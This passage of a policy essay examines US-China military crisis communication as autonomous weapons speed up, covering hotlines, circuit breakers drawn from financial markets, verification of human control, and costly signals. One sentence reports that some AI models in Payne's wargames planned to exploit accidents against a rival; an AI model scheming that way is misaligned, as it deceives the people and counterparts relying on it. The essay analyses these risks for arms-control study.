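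American sanctions have also hindered military talks. In 2018 Washington sanctioned the Chinese military's equipment department and its head, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian weapons. China cancelled a meeting of the two joint staffs in protest, according to Stokes and Cooper. Li became defence minister in 2023 while still under sanctions, and Beijing cited them when it turned down a meeting between him and Austin that June. China could have accepted the meeting anyway, but the US could also have lifted the sanctions.

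The United States has also let dialogue lapse. Haenle notes that the first Trump administration abandoned a regular high-level security dialogue with China in 2019, and that exchanges between the two militaries fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year under Trump.

### What speed adds

Faster targeting gives commanders further reasons to avoid using hotlines. There is less evidence for these reasons, because no public case shows a commander ignoring a hotline to keep up with targeting software.

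To explain why its frigate fired, Blue has to describe some of what its sensors detected, which reveals to Red how well they work. Blue may therefore stay quiet, but this is an inference from militaries' general habits of secrecy, and they do sometimes reveal such information when it suits them. In March 2022, for example, Pakistan publicly described the path of the stray Indian missile, which showed how well its radars had tracked it.

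Qi wants a channel for AI incidents used only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, faked or spreading, leaving blame for later. The two sides would exchange a few items, such as the time window, the sector affected and any signs that someone had fed the system false signals. Even this would give something away, because if one side admits that false signals fooled its software, the other learns a trick that works.

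A rival may also use a call to gain time for an attack. Stokes and Cooper report a worry that China would answer only to stall. Commanders can point to 1941, when Japanese envoys were still negotiating in Washington while Japan's carriers sailed towards Pearl Harbor. This risk justifies keeping crews at their stations during a call, but it is a poor reason to refuse one, because talking does Blue little harm as long as its ships can still defend themselves.

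The best-supported reason is the fear that a call will give away a strike. In August 1998 the US fired cruise missiles across Pakistan at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan. Officials worried that Pakistan would mistake the missiles for an Indian attack, but also that an early warning would reach the targets. So General Joseph Ralston, the second-ranking US officer, told Pakistan's army chief at about the time the missiles were due. Osama bin Laden survived, and some in Washington suspected that a Pakistani official had tipped him off anyway. When US forces raided bin Laden's house in Pakistan in 2011, the US told Islamabad only afterwards. Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, said the Pakistanis "might alert the targets". Pakistan was a partner at the time, and a rival would presumably get less notice.

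AI-assisted targeting brings more fleeting targets within reach, so a commander has more to lose by holding fire during a hotline call, even if he has nothing against hotlines. A commander who was too slow to hit a briefly parked launcher lost nothing by waiting. Once software makes him fast enough, he loses the target if he waits through a three-hour call. Both militaries also train their officers to keep the initiative, as the Quincy Institute notes.

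This reason doesn't apply to fixed targets, such as the radar station in the strait, or to calls in which neither side asks for a delay. For example, Blue could tell Red that it had fired at one boat and planned nothing else, without giving up any target it still wanted.

### Why sign, then?

China has often negotiated channels just after a crisis or a period of poor relations. Freeman and McFarland trace the 1998 presidential phone link to talks that followed the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis. The Defense Telephone Link agreement came in 2008, after a year of quarrels over a Chinese anti-satellite test and a cancelled port visit. The two memoranda of 2014 followed American indictments of Chinese hackers. Negotiating a channel is a good way to repair relations and gives leaders something to announce.

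Signing a hotline agreement is also easy, because neither government knows yet which of them will urgently need news in the next crisis and which will gain by keeping quiet. Once a crisis starts, they know, and the government with the advantage then has a reason to leave calls unanswered. The agreement contains no penalty for doing so. Hu says the 2014 rules need a good political atmosphere to operate, which in practice means they work best when relations are good and there is less need for them.

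China does use the link when it wants to communicate. Stokes and Cooper cite a Pentagon report that the Chinese military once used it to request a call with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea. They also report that the link carried only four calls between 2008 and 2014, and that China twice cut it off for long periods in protest.

People who want the hotline to work disagree about how often to use it. The Singapore analyst Kevin Chen argues in *A Crisis in Communication* (2023) that the two governments need to build trust first and should keep the line for true emergencies. Zhang Tuosheng, who concedes that the high-level hotlines have not been effective, wants more frequent calls at shorter notice. I find Zhang's advice more convincing because officials who never use a line are unlikely to start in the middle of a crisis. However, the Pentagon's test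 calls to Beijing show that routine use is not enough.

Chinese experts also disagree about what to negotiate next. Zhang Gaosheng wants hotlines at several levels, open around the clock. In June 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advised the two countries to deepen the principles they already shared on military AI rather than rush into substantive military talks. Events have so far followed the sequence Sun recommended, since the Shenzhen pledge came while the memorandum on crisis communication was apparently still unsigned.

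## Can automated forces be slowed down during a crisis?

The Shenzhen pledge would not have slowed either navy in the strait, because officers there already approved every missile launch. Blue and Red would have had to fire less often to give their ministries time to talk. Commanders can slow their fire in several ways, but jamming weakens most of these methods and a rival could see few of them.

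| Method | How it slows a force | If communications are jammed | Could a rival see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and target type | The weapon stops at a boundary, a time or an unlisted target until someone gives a new order | Still works, because the weapon carries the limits with it, though it may lose track of its position | The area, over time; the rest hardly at all |
| Extra approval above an escalation threshold | A more senior officer must sign for certain strikes | The request may never arrive, so a default set in advance decides | No |
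| Switching from automatic to supervised mode | A person watches or approves what the weapon did alone | The weapon must stop or go back to acting alone | No |
| Pulling forces apart | Longer distances leave more time to react | The order may not arrive, but distance already gained remains | Yes |
| Automatic pause | Firing stops for a set time when violence crosses a threshold | Each weapon can stop by itself, but they may count differently | Only that firing has stopped |

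Simple limits would have helped a lot in the strait. If Blue had limited its software to proposing targets at sea, Red's radar would never have appeared on the frigate's list. If Blue had required a fleet commander's signature for any strike on Red's territory, someone with time to ask what else the radar was for would have reviewed the request. Neither rule would have stopped the frigate from defending itself against the boat.

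More distance would have helped with the boat, because a boat travelling at 40 knots takes about 40 minutes to cover 50 km, enough time for several radio calls and a warning shot. An anti-ship missile covers the same distance in about three minutes, so moving ships apart helps much less against missiles.

Limits on targets are harder to write than limits on area. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

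Rules requiring extra approval can also be vague about what to do in a crisis. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. They want more human involvement when risk is high but would allow more automation when time is short. A crisis between rival militaries would be both risky and short of time, and the essay doesn't settle which consideration should prevail.

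### When the link fails

Jamming creates a dilemma for any method that relies on a person. Suppose Blue's drones need human approval to attack, and Red jams the link. If Blue has programmed the drones to hold fire when they lose contact, Red can stop their attacks by jamming. If Blue has programmed them to keep attacking, the human check disappears when the fighting is worst. A military that expects jamming will be tempted to let them keep attacking.

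Some drones used in the war in Ukraine are already designed to keep operating without a pilot's signal. Tan reports that the drones Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, although operators still chose the targets. Russia had deployed the V2U drone that February. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can operate with no control link, and it can reportedly find and attack targets by itself.

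A drone without a communications link can't receive a ceasefire order. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warns of this in *AI and International Stability* (2021) and compares it to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they hadn't yet heard that their governments had made peace. In May 2025, the Indian and Pakistani generals who agreed on a ceasefire allowed 85 minutes for their orders to take effect. A drone with four hours of battery life, launched just before their call and out of contact, could have kept attacking for more than two and a half hours after the deadline.

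Time limits set before launch solve much of this problem. If Blue's drones stop attacking after an hour unless they receive a fresh order, a ceasefire takes hold within an hour even if communications are jammed. The drawbacks are that Blue has to launch replacements more often and Red can try to wait the drones out.

Red also has a reason not to jam the link between Blue's fleet commander and his drones during a crisis, because the commander may be the only person who can order them to hold fire.

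Some US senators want to write a few of these controls into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would require human supervision of autonomous systems, ways to intervene or shut them down, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could show, before a crisis starts, how often such systems go wrong. The bill was only one committee's draft, and operators cannot take manual control of a drone they cannot contact. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for the testing office that would have to check the systems.

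### Five seconds in Chicago

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when it crosses a set threshold, so it needs no order from a commander. Financial markets have used circuit breakers under real pressure, with one apparent success and one clear failure.

The success came in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the staffs of two US regulators, which says the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". The program therefore sold more when other traders bought and sold more, a little like the two drone rules that reinforced each other over the strait.

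The contract's price fell by 5.2% between 2:40 and 2:45:28, according to the 2010 testimony that Gensler, the chairman of the futures regulator, gave Congress five days later. By the end of that fall, the remaining offers to buy amounted to less than 1% of the number in the morning. The exchange's software detected that further trades might set off a chain of automatic sales and stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. Trading reopened with an auction, and the price steadied and soon began to recover.

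CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company had an interest in saying so, and one event can't prove the claim, but the big seller's behaviour supports it. The seller had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51 while the price rose, so the recovery didn't depend on the seller stopping.

A five-second pause was enough because the traders' computers needed only a price to decide whether to buy. Blue and Red would need an explanation from each other, which took about three hours in the strait. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short even in finance if major news broke, and in a military crisis major news has usually just broken.

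The pause also applied only to the exchange that ordered it. Elsewhere, the prices of many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Procter & Gamble shares opened at $61.91, fell to $39.37 and closed at $60.95, according to the trading magazine The TRADE. Executives from Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange told Congress that a circuit breaker for a single share would have to work on every venue where the share was traded. A consultant saw no serious obstacle to this, since the venues only had to agree among themselves.

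### Four days in China

China's stock market circuit breakers failed almost at once. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading across the market for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33 p.m. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., leaving about one minute of trading between the two halts. The regulator suspended the breakers that evening. It said they had amplified the market's swings, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland.

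The usual explanation is a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being trapped by a halt sell before it comes, and so trigger it. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second data from Chinese index futures. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely. Traders wanted to trade more urgently, but the supply of orders to trade against didn't grow. In the comparison period without breakers, which included a fall big enough to have triggered one, the distance to where the limit would have been made no significant difference.

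They found no such change in the general price trend or in ordinary volatility. By contrast, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which volatility rises sharply near the limit, and they report that market data support it. Studies of other markets have found no magnet effect at all. The breakers may also be blamed too much for that week. A six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and BOFIT thinks this partly explains investors' nervousness. It also reports a complaint that the limits were too tight, since they would have halted trading 20 times the previous summer.

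Still, a military pause could cause a similar rush. Suppose Blue and Red have agreed to stop all firing for three hours once their combined total reaches 20 missiles. They have fired 15, and Blue has five missiles aimed at launchers that will have moved by the time the pause ends. Blue's commander now has a reason to fire all five, although he might otherwise have waited. Red's commander can make the same calculation, so each also fears that the other will use up the allowance.

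A different trigger might weaken this incentive. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt tied to volatility does less harm than one tied to a price level. By analogy, a military breaker could respond to the rate of fire. Three missiles in a minute would trip it, for example, so a commander couldn't beat it by rushing to fire a large salvo. This is only an analogy, and a halt after the first salvo wouldn't help if that salvo was large enough to win.

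### A war has no exchange

The best-developed proposal for a military circuit breaker is in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, which an American infantry commander wrote with a mathematician and a former bond trader. They propose an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. International treaties would require every military AI system to contain a breaker tied to the metric. If fighting grew too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back attacks on all sides, but surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

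The essay acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that Blue and Red have no referee. The exchange in Chicago stopped every trader at the same instant, so none of them had to trust the others to stop. Blue and Red would each have to count the missiles, reach the same total and obey their own software even when obeying might mean losing a battle. They could easily disagree about the count, since navies often don't know whether a missile came from a ship, an aircraft or an ally of the other side. A ship that had not heard about the last three launches would keep firing after others had stopped.

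Keeping surveillance on would calm both sides, since neither would be blind during the pause. But the exemption in the essay also covers target acquisition, so both navies could spend the three-hour pause adding to their target lists. The minute after the pause might then be more dangerous than the minute before it. When the Chinese stock market reopened after a pause on 7 January 2016, it hit its next limit in only a minute.

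A pause may also help an aggressor who has already taken what he wants. Red could land troops on an undefended island while firing few shots, keeping the metric low, and then rely on the breaker when Blue tried to take the island back. The essay suggests designing the metric to catch subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. It treats the short-term tactical defeats that defenders might suffer as acceptable if they avoid a wider war. Governments whose territory is at stake probably won't accept such defeats, because the troops may still be on the island when the pause ends.

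The essay also puts slightly too much blame on high-frequency trading algorithms for the 2010 crash. It calls them the primary drivers, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. A very large order met a market with few buyers. If war resembles this, Blue can't protect itself simply by removing software that behaves strangely.

An automatic pause inside one military is much more realistic. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes software that watches for passing civilians or symbols marking humanitarian sites and can pause an attack when it detects them. Blue could use the same idea to stop its own drones when they had fired more than a set number of times in ten minutes. This would not require a treaty, but Blue would have to be willing to stop first. No military seems to have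 publicly rehearsed such a slowdown in a crisis. The flash war essay suggests that the Pentagon's AI office start with simulations.

### Does the slower side lose?

A commander who slows his forces when the enemy does not may lose ships that he could have saved. When analysis is ten times faster in the illustrative kill chain, a strike takes 25.5 minutes, just quick enough to hit a launcher that parks for 30. Ten more minutes of review let the launcher escape, and its missiles may then hit Blue's ships. Red does not take on this added risk if it leaves its own weapons on automatic.

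Submarine warfare shows how a restraint can fail when following it is too dangerous. For centuries, European states had rules for attacking merchant ships, including duties towards their crews. In the First World War, submarines could follow these rules only by surfacing, which put them at risk of attack. Attempts to regulate submarines early in the 20th century failed, CNAS writes, because the incentive to break the rules was too strong. A limit on automated weapons would probably fail too if following it regularly got a military's own crews killed.

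Blue can avoid much of this drawback by slowing only some of its weapons. It can leave its guns on automatic against incoming missiles and require more approval for weapons that attack Red's coast. Its ships are then no easier to hit by surprise, although Blue gives up some chances to destroy launchers before they fire.

CNAS suggests a "shoot-second posture" for uncrewed craft, meaning that they fire only if fired upon. If every navy adopted it, no uncrewed craft would start a fight. The posture suits a drone boat because losing one costs money but no lives. A frigate with 200 people aboard can't reasonably wait for the first hit, so Blue's officer would still have had to decide what to do about the faulty boat.

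A force that can survive a first strike can wait without losing its ability to respond, as the earlier model of waiting showed. Spreading aircraft across more airfields may therefore give a government more time than changing any setting in its targeting software.

A single pause before attack drones are switched to automatic can cause less delay than a pause before every strike. Suppose Blue requires senior officers to hold a 30-minute review before anyone makes the switch. This delay happens once, usually before the shooting starts, and Blue's missile defences stay on throughout. If Blue instead adds ten minutes to each of 20 consecutive strikes, the delay comes to more than three hours under fire. A review before the switch might also discourage leaders from changing the setting merely to show resolve, as players did in RAND's wargame. But the review would be too slow for a surprise attack,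 so commanders would probably demand an exception, which an anxious commander could use too early.

Washington is meanwhile reorganizing its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee also wants a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with responsibility for doctrine. Such a command could make a slowdown easier by writing one rule for all the services on who may switch a weapon to automatic, but it will probably face more pressure to get drones into service quickly.

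### Could the other side check?

If both sides slowed down together, neither would be at a disadvantage, but each would have to believe that the other had slowed down. That is hard because changing a software setting leaves no visible trace. Tan writes that the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still has to make the final decision to attack. The drone looks the same whether its owner keeps that rule or drops it. Tan adds that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so a commander could presumably change their status with an order.

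Inspections would help less than they do with missiles or chemical weapons. The flash war essay cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors look for substances and equipment that take time to make and hide. Blue could change the code in its drones within hours of Red's inspectors reading it. Blue would also be reluctant to show them the code, because it would reveal how to fool the drones.

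Red could try to infer the setting from how quickly Blue reacts. If Blue's boats usually respond to an approach within two seconds, no person is approving each response. But a slow response is only weak evidence of human approval, because an engineer can program a machine to wait a minute and a half.

Peaceful encounters are also weak evidence that Blue has taken its boats off automatic. Suppose Blue has secretly left them on automatic, and that an automatic boat wrongly opens fire in one close encounter in 100. The chance that Red sees no shot in 20 encounters is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Red would need roughly 300 quiet encounters to bring that chance down to 5%, and a crisis would be over long before then.

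Rules about behaviour are much easier to check than rules about software because, as CNAS points out, a rival can see where a drone goes and what it does but can't see its code. CNAS proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their ships. US and Chinese ships and planes have continued to have dangerous encounters despite their countries' own agreements, but such rules can still limit the damage. When Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020, both sides generally kept to earlier agreements and avoided firearms, which CNAS thinks probably reduced deaths.

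Agreed no-go areas for autonomous weapons are the easiest to monitor but perhaps the hardest to negotiate. Rival drones are most likely to meet in places that both governments claim, and each government may fear that keeping its drones away will look like giving up its claim. CNAS thinks such areas work best where the two sides already agree that a zone is in dispute and have military arrangements for it.

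A distance limit also gives warning when one side cheats. If Blue breaks a promise to keep its armed boats 50 km from Red's ships, Red's radar can show them coming, and Red has about 40 minutes to call Blue and ask why. If Blue instead promises to keep its boats in supervised mode and breaks that promise, Red may not find out until one of them fires.

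## What can one side credibly signal to the other about its automated forces?

If one of Blue's boats fires by mistake, Blue will tell Red that it malfunctioned. Blue would say the same thing if it had ordered the shot and wanted a few minutes without retaliation before firing again. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending it, so a liar and an honest sender would both send it. A costly signal is an act that a side with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating.

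Suppose Red thinks there is a 50% chance that the shot was the start of an attack. Blue would say "malfunction" either way, so hearing it leaves Red at 50%. Now suppose Blue also pulls its other boats back 50 km. An honest Blue would do this nine times out of ten, and an attacking Blue, which needs those boats, only two times out of ten. Red's estimate of the chance of an attack becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

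In the earlier example, a government was better off striking once it put the chance of an attack above 40%. If Red has the same critical risk, it strikes after the phone call alone but holds fire after the withdrawal.

How much Red learns when Blue withdraws its boats depends on how much the withdrawal would weaken an attack. If Blue also has missiles ashore that can reach Red's ships, it loses little by moving its boats even if it plans to attack, so Red learns little from the move.

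### What would make an explanation believable?

| What Blue does | Why an attacker would avoid it | When Red can tell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops firing at once | It gives up the chance to hit Red again before Red recovers | Within minutes | An attacker may pause anyway, to reload |
| Pulls its boats back | It loses position and surprise | Within minutes, by radar | Other weapons may stay in range |
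| Shares the boat's logs | They would show an order to fire | After days or weeks | Blue could edit them |
| Pays compensation | It costs money and embarrassment | After months or years | The sum is small next to what a war could win |
| Follows a rule agreed beforehand | It must break the rule to attack | At once, if Red can observe the behaviour | Red may doubt that the rule binds Blue |

Logs would be excellent evidence if Red could trust them, since they would show whether a commander's order came before the shot. But a log is a computer file, which can be altered. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*,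 write that AI has nothing comparable yet.

Cryptography could solve part of this. Every minute, each Blue boat could send Red a hash of its log, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents but changes if anyone alters a single character. After an incident, Blue would hand over the log for those minutes, and Red would check it against the fingerprints. Blue could no longer rewrite the log without Red noticing, though it could still have programmed the boat to write a false one. Red could also learn something from an honest log about how to fool the boat, so Blue would hesitate to release it.

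Compensation comes too late to stop a crisis. The United States paid China $28 million for the embassy it bombed in Belgrade and $4.5 million to the victims, but many people in China still doubt that the bombing was a mistake. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died. Payments like these may help repair relations, and a government that expects to pay has a reason to test its software properly.

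*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sorts costly signals into four kinds. The paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the categories also apply to a boat in a strait. A sunk cost can't be recovered whatever happens next, like the fuel and position Blue loses by withdrawing. Tying hands means arranging a penalty that Blue suffers only if it breaks its word, for example by having its minister promise on television that no armed boat will enter the strait for a week. Installment costs recur over time, as they would if Blue agreed to put a crewed ship beside every armed drone for a year. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can earn them back by behaving well. For example, Blue could deposit money with a neutral country and recover it after a month without shots.

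Patell and Guest also describe two problems with such signals. First, a signal must cost more than a hostile state could gain by being believed. If catching Red off guard were worth 60 to an attacking Blue, a gesture that cost it 5 would prove nothing. Second, intentions change. Blue may be honest about the malfunction at 03:00, then see an opportunity at 04:00 with Red's ships standing down. Some of the models in Payne's wargames produced plans to exploit accidents in much this way.

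### Rules fixed in advance

A rule that Blue adopts before the crisis can make even a cheap signal informative. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) show this for a state that wants a rival to believe it would fight for something, such as an island. Without a rule, a state that would back down has good reason to copy the signals of a state that would fight, so the determined state has to hold an exercise so expensive that the other would not copy it.

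In Sawada and colleagues' model, a state commits to how its actions will depend on its resolve before it knows how much it will care about the island. Because it can't later choose a misleading action, its actions only have to be distinguishable from each other, and the cheapest ones that meet this condition are enough. The state can still decide whether to fight. Sawada and colleagues suggest that governments could bind themselves through laws and automated systems, and mention DEFCON, the US scale of alert levels, as a partial precedent.

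The same reasoning works for reassurance. Suppose Blue builds its boats to report to Red within seconds if they fire without a human order. Blue gives up almost nothing by sending the report, but it is still informative because an attack that a commander ordered would not produce one, and Blue's officials can't decide afterwards whether to send it.

Red has to believe that Blue can't send the report by hand. A rival can watch the planes and crews that move when DEFCON changes, but it can't see a few lines of code. A law is more visible, but a government can secretly break or reinterpret it.

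When a side follows fixed rules, its silence also becomes a signal. In some versions of the model, only the irresolute state takes the costly action, so inaction signals resolve. If Red learns to expect a report after every accidental shot, it will conclude that a shot without a report was deliberate, so a broken antenna could make an accident look like an attack.

### How automation blurs the usual signals

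Navies and air forces routinely communicate through their movements. A fighter pilot may tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath, an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's CNAS report. The gesture works because the missiles are real and a person evidently chose to show them.

An armed drone that turns towards a ship might be carrying out a threat, following a rule its programmers wrote two years ago, or malfunctioning. CNAS notes that people can follow broad guidance, such as to defend a claim without starting a war, while a machine follows its program even when the program no longer suits the situation. Rivals have always had some doubt about whether a captain was acting on orders, and with drones they also have to ask whether anyone intended the action.

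This ambiguity also helps a government that wants to test a rival's defences and deny it afterwards, because the more often drones really do malfunction, the more believable a claimed malfunction becomes. Blue could send a boat to see how Red's radars respond, then say it was faulty. Red would sensibly treat repeated malfunctions as deliberate, but then it would also disbelieve Blue when the malfunctions were real.

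Outsiders can't easily tell military AI software from civilian software, or a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a discussion among American and Chinese experts.

Uncrewed craft can, however, make some signals clearer. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian general said afterwards that his forces had spared a crewed American plane flying nearby. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. Both governments used the absence of a crew to signal restraint.

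### Can a machine make a threat more believable?

Removing people from a decision can strengthen a threat, even though it weakens reassurance. In Schelling's game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now knows that he can't swerve. Similarly, a rival may doubt a leader's threat of nuclear war because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer known to launch automatically makes the threat more credible, because no one has to choose to carry it out.

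The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Once officers had switched it on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a bunker, who made the final decision. The system entered service around 1985 but became public knowledge in the West only in the early 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, so Moscow gained almost nothing from it as a signal.

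Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft on Russian forces in Estonia, then a threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. The threat either left the launch decision to Putin or gave it to an AI system that would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

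After the vague warning in the first study, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, that share rose to 56%, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. The table compares only the two explicit threats, to show what automation added.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
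|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Not significantly | Yes; support for crossing it was about 9 points lower |
| Did it raise the perceived risk of an accidental launch? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No (28.2% against 26.3%) |

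Schwartz and Horowitz made the second study a harder test by removing a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. That sentence may have produced part of the effect in the first study.

It is puzzling that automation made the politicians more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought they could more easily justify backing down to voters when the threat was unprecedented. The sample was 117 people and the effect was modest, so chance may also have contributed.

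The experiment's most important limit is that, in its scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. In a real crisis, Britain would have to work that out from Russian statements, and Russia would have strong reason to bluff. Four years earlier, Horowitz and Scharre had made the same objection in a CNAS report, giving a declared "dead hand" as an example of a claim that rivals would not believe. So the experiment is decent evidence that a proven automatic threat frightens people a little more than a human one, but it doesn't show how a government could prove that its threat is automatic.

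Even a believable automatic threat would be dangerous. In the model by Sawada and colleagues, a penalty for backing down that is large enough to make every defender fight produces more wars than costly gestures do, because some challengers attack anyway and defenders who would otherwise have conceded now fight. An automatic system adds the risk of a false alarm. If Red announced that its missiles would launch automatically if anyone attacked its coastal radar, Blue might leave the radar alone. But a fault in the radar's power supply could look like an attack and trigger a launch that Blue could not persuade anyone to stop.

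### Rules that only people may break

Several proposals are meant to reduce the number of acts whose origin is unclear. Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published theirs in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. An autonomous program could exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell.

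Sisson's rule can't by itself make Washington's or Beijing's denials more believable, since neither government can see who started a program on the other's computers. Its main benefit is that, if both governments obey it, machines will start fewer attacks that either would have to explain. A government that has signed the rule also can't blame its software for an attack without admitting a serious breach, so it has more reason to keep that software under control.

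Jiang proposes similar red lines, under which AI could not decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. In his earlier paper (Jiang 2026, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*), he also wants the two countries to explore a promise not to attack each other's AI in those systems, for example by feeding it false data. He would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, starting in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. The ban would simplify a crisis there, because nobody would have to wonder whether an approaching drone carried a nuclear warhead. It would still depend on trust, because a warhead inside a drone is hard to see.

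He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one the two countries could use the phrase to mean different amounts of machine autonomy. For example, the officer on the Blue frigate approved two strikes in ninety seconds. Blue might sincerely call that human control, while Red might think it a formality, and each would then accuse the other of breaking the promise.

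American and Chinese experts are some way from an agreed definition of human control. The Chinese delegation wrote its own counterpart to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that the two sides had not settled on a common version, and that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants governments to be able to demonstrate control, since human approval is often symbolic. A definition that includes a minimum review time or a record of the officer's reasons would give them something to demonstrate.

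Kahl suggests a narrower pledge that a person must authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one navy shadows another. If both sides kept it, neither could blame a shot on its software. However, both navies in the strait would have complied with it and still fired.

### Marking the machines

The autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre propose would cover dangerous manoeuvres. Governments would also share information about where they planned to deploy autonomous systems, consult when questions arose, and possibly run a hotline for incidents.

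The most useful precedent for automated forces is maritime prize law, the rules that European states developed for capturing ships in wartime. Warships and licensed private raiders spent months at sea out of contact with their governments, much as a drone may lose its link. Prize law set out which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how captors should treat crews, so a rival could judge a captain by those rules without knowing his orders.

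Some argue that the best rules are ones that a state harms itself by breaking. An army that shoots soldiers who surrender will soon face enemies who fight to the death. For drones, a government could announce that its autonomous ships will return fire. A rival who wants to avoid a fight would know what to do, just as a driver does when told which side of the road others will use. A false announcement might make the sender slightly safer at first, but a rival could expose it by firing once.

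Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking drones with paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. These signals are harder to make credible because a side can gain by lying in either direction. Blue might mark a supervised boat as automatic so that Red keeps its distance, or mark an automatic boat as supervised so that Red lets it come close. Many drones also switch modes during a mission, so a painted marking would soon be wrong. A light could change with the mode, but Red would have to trust that it showed the true mode.

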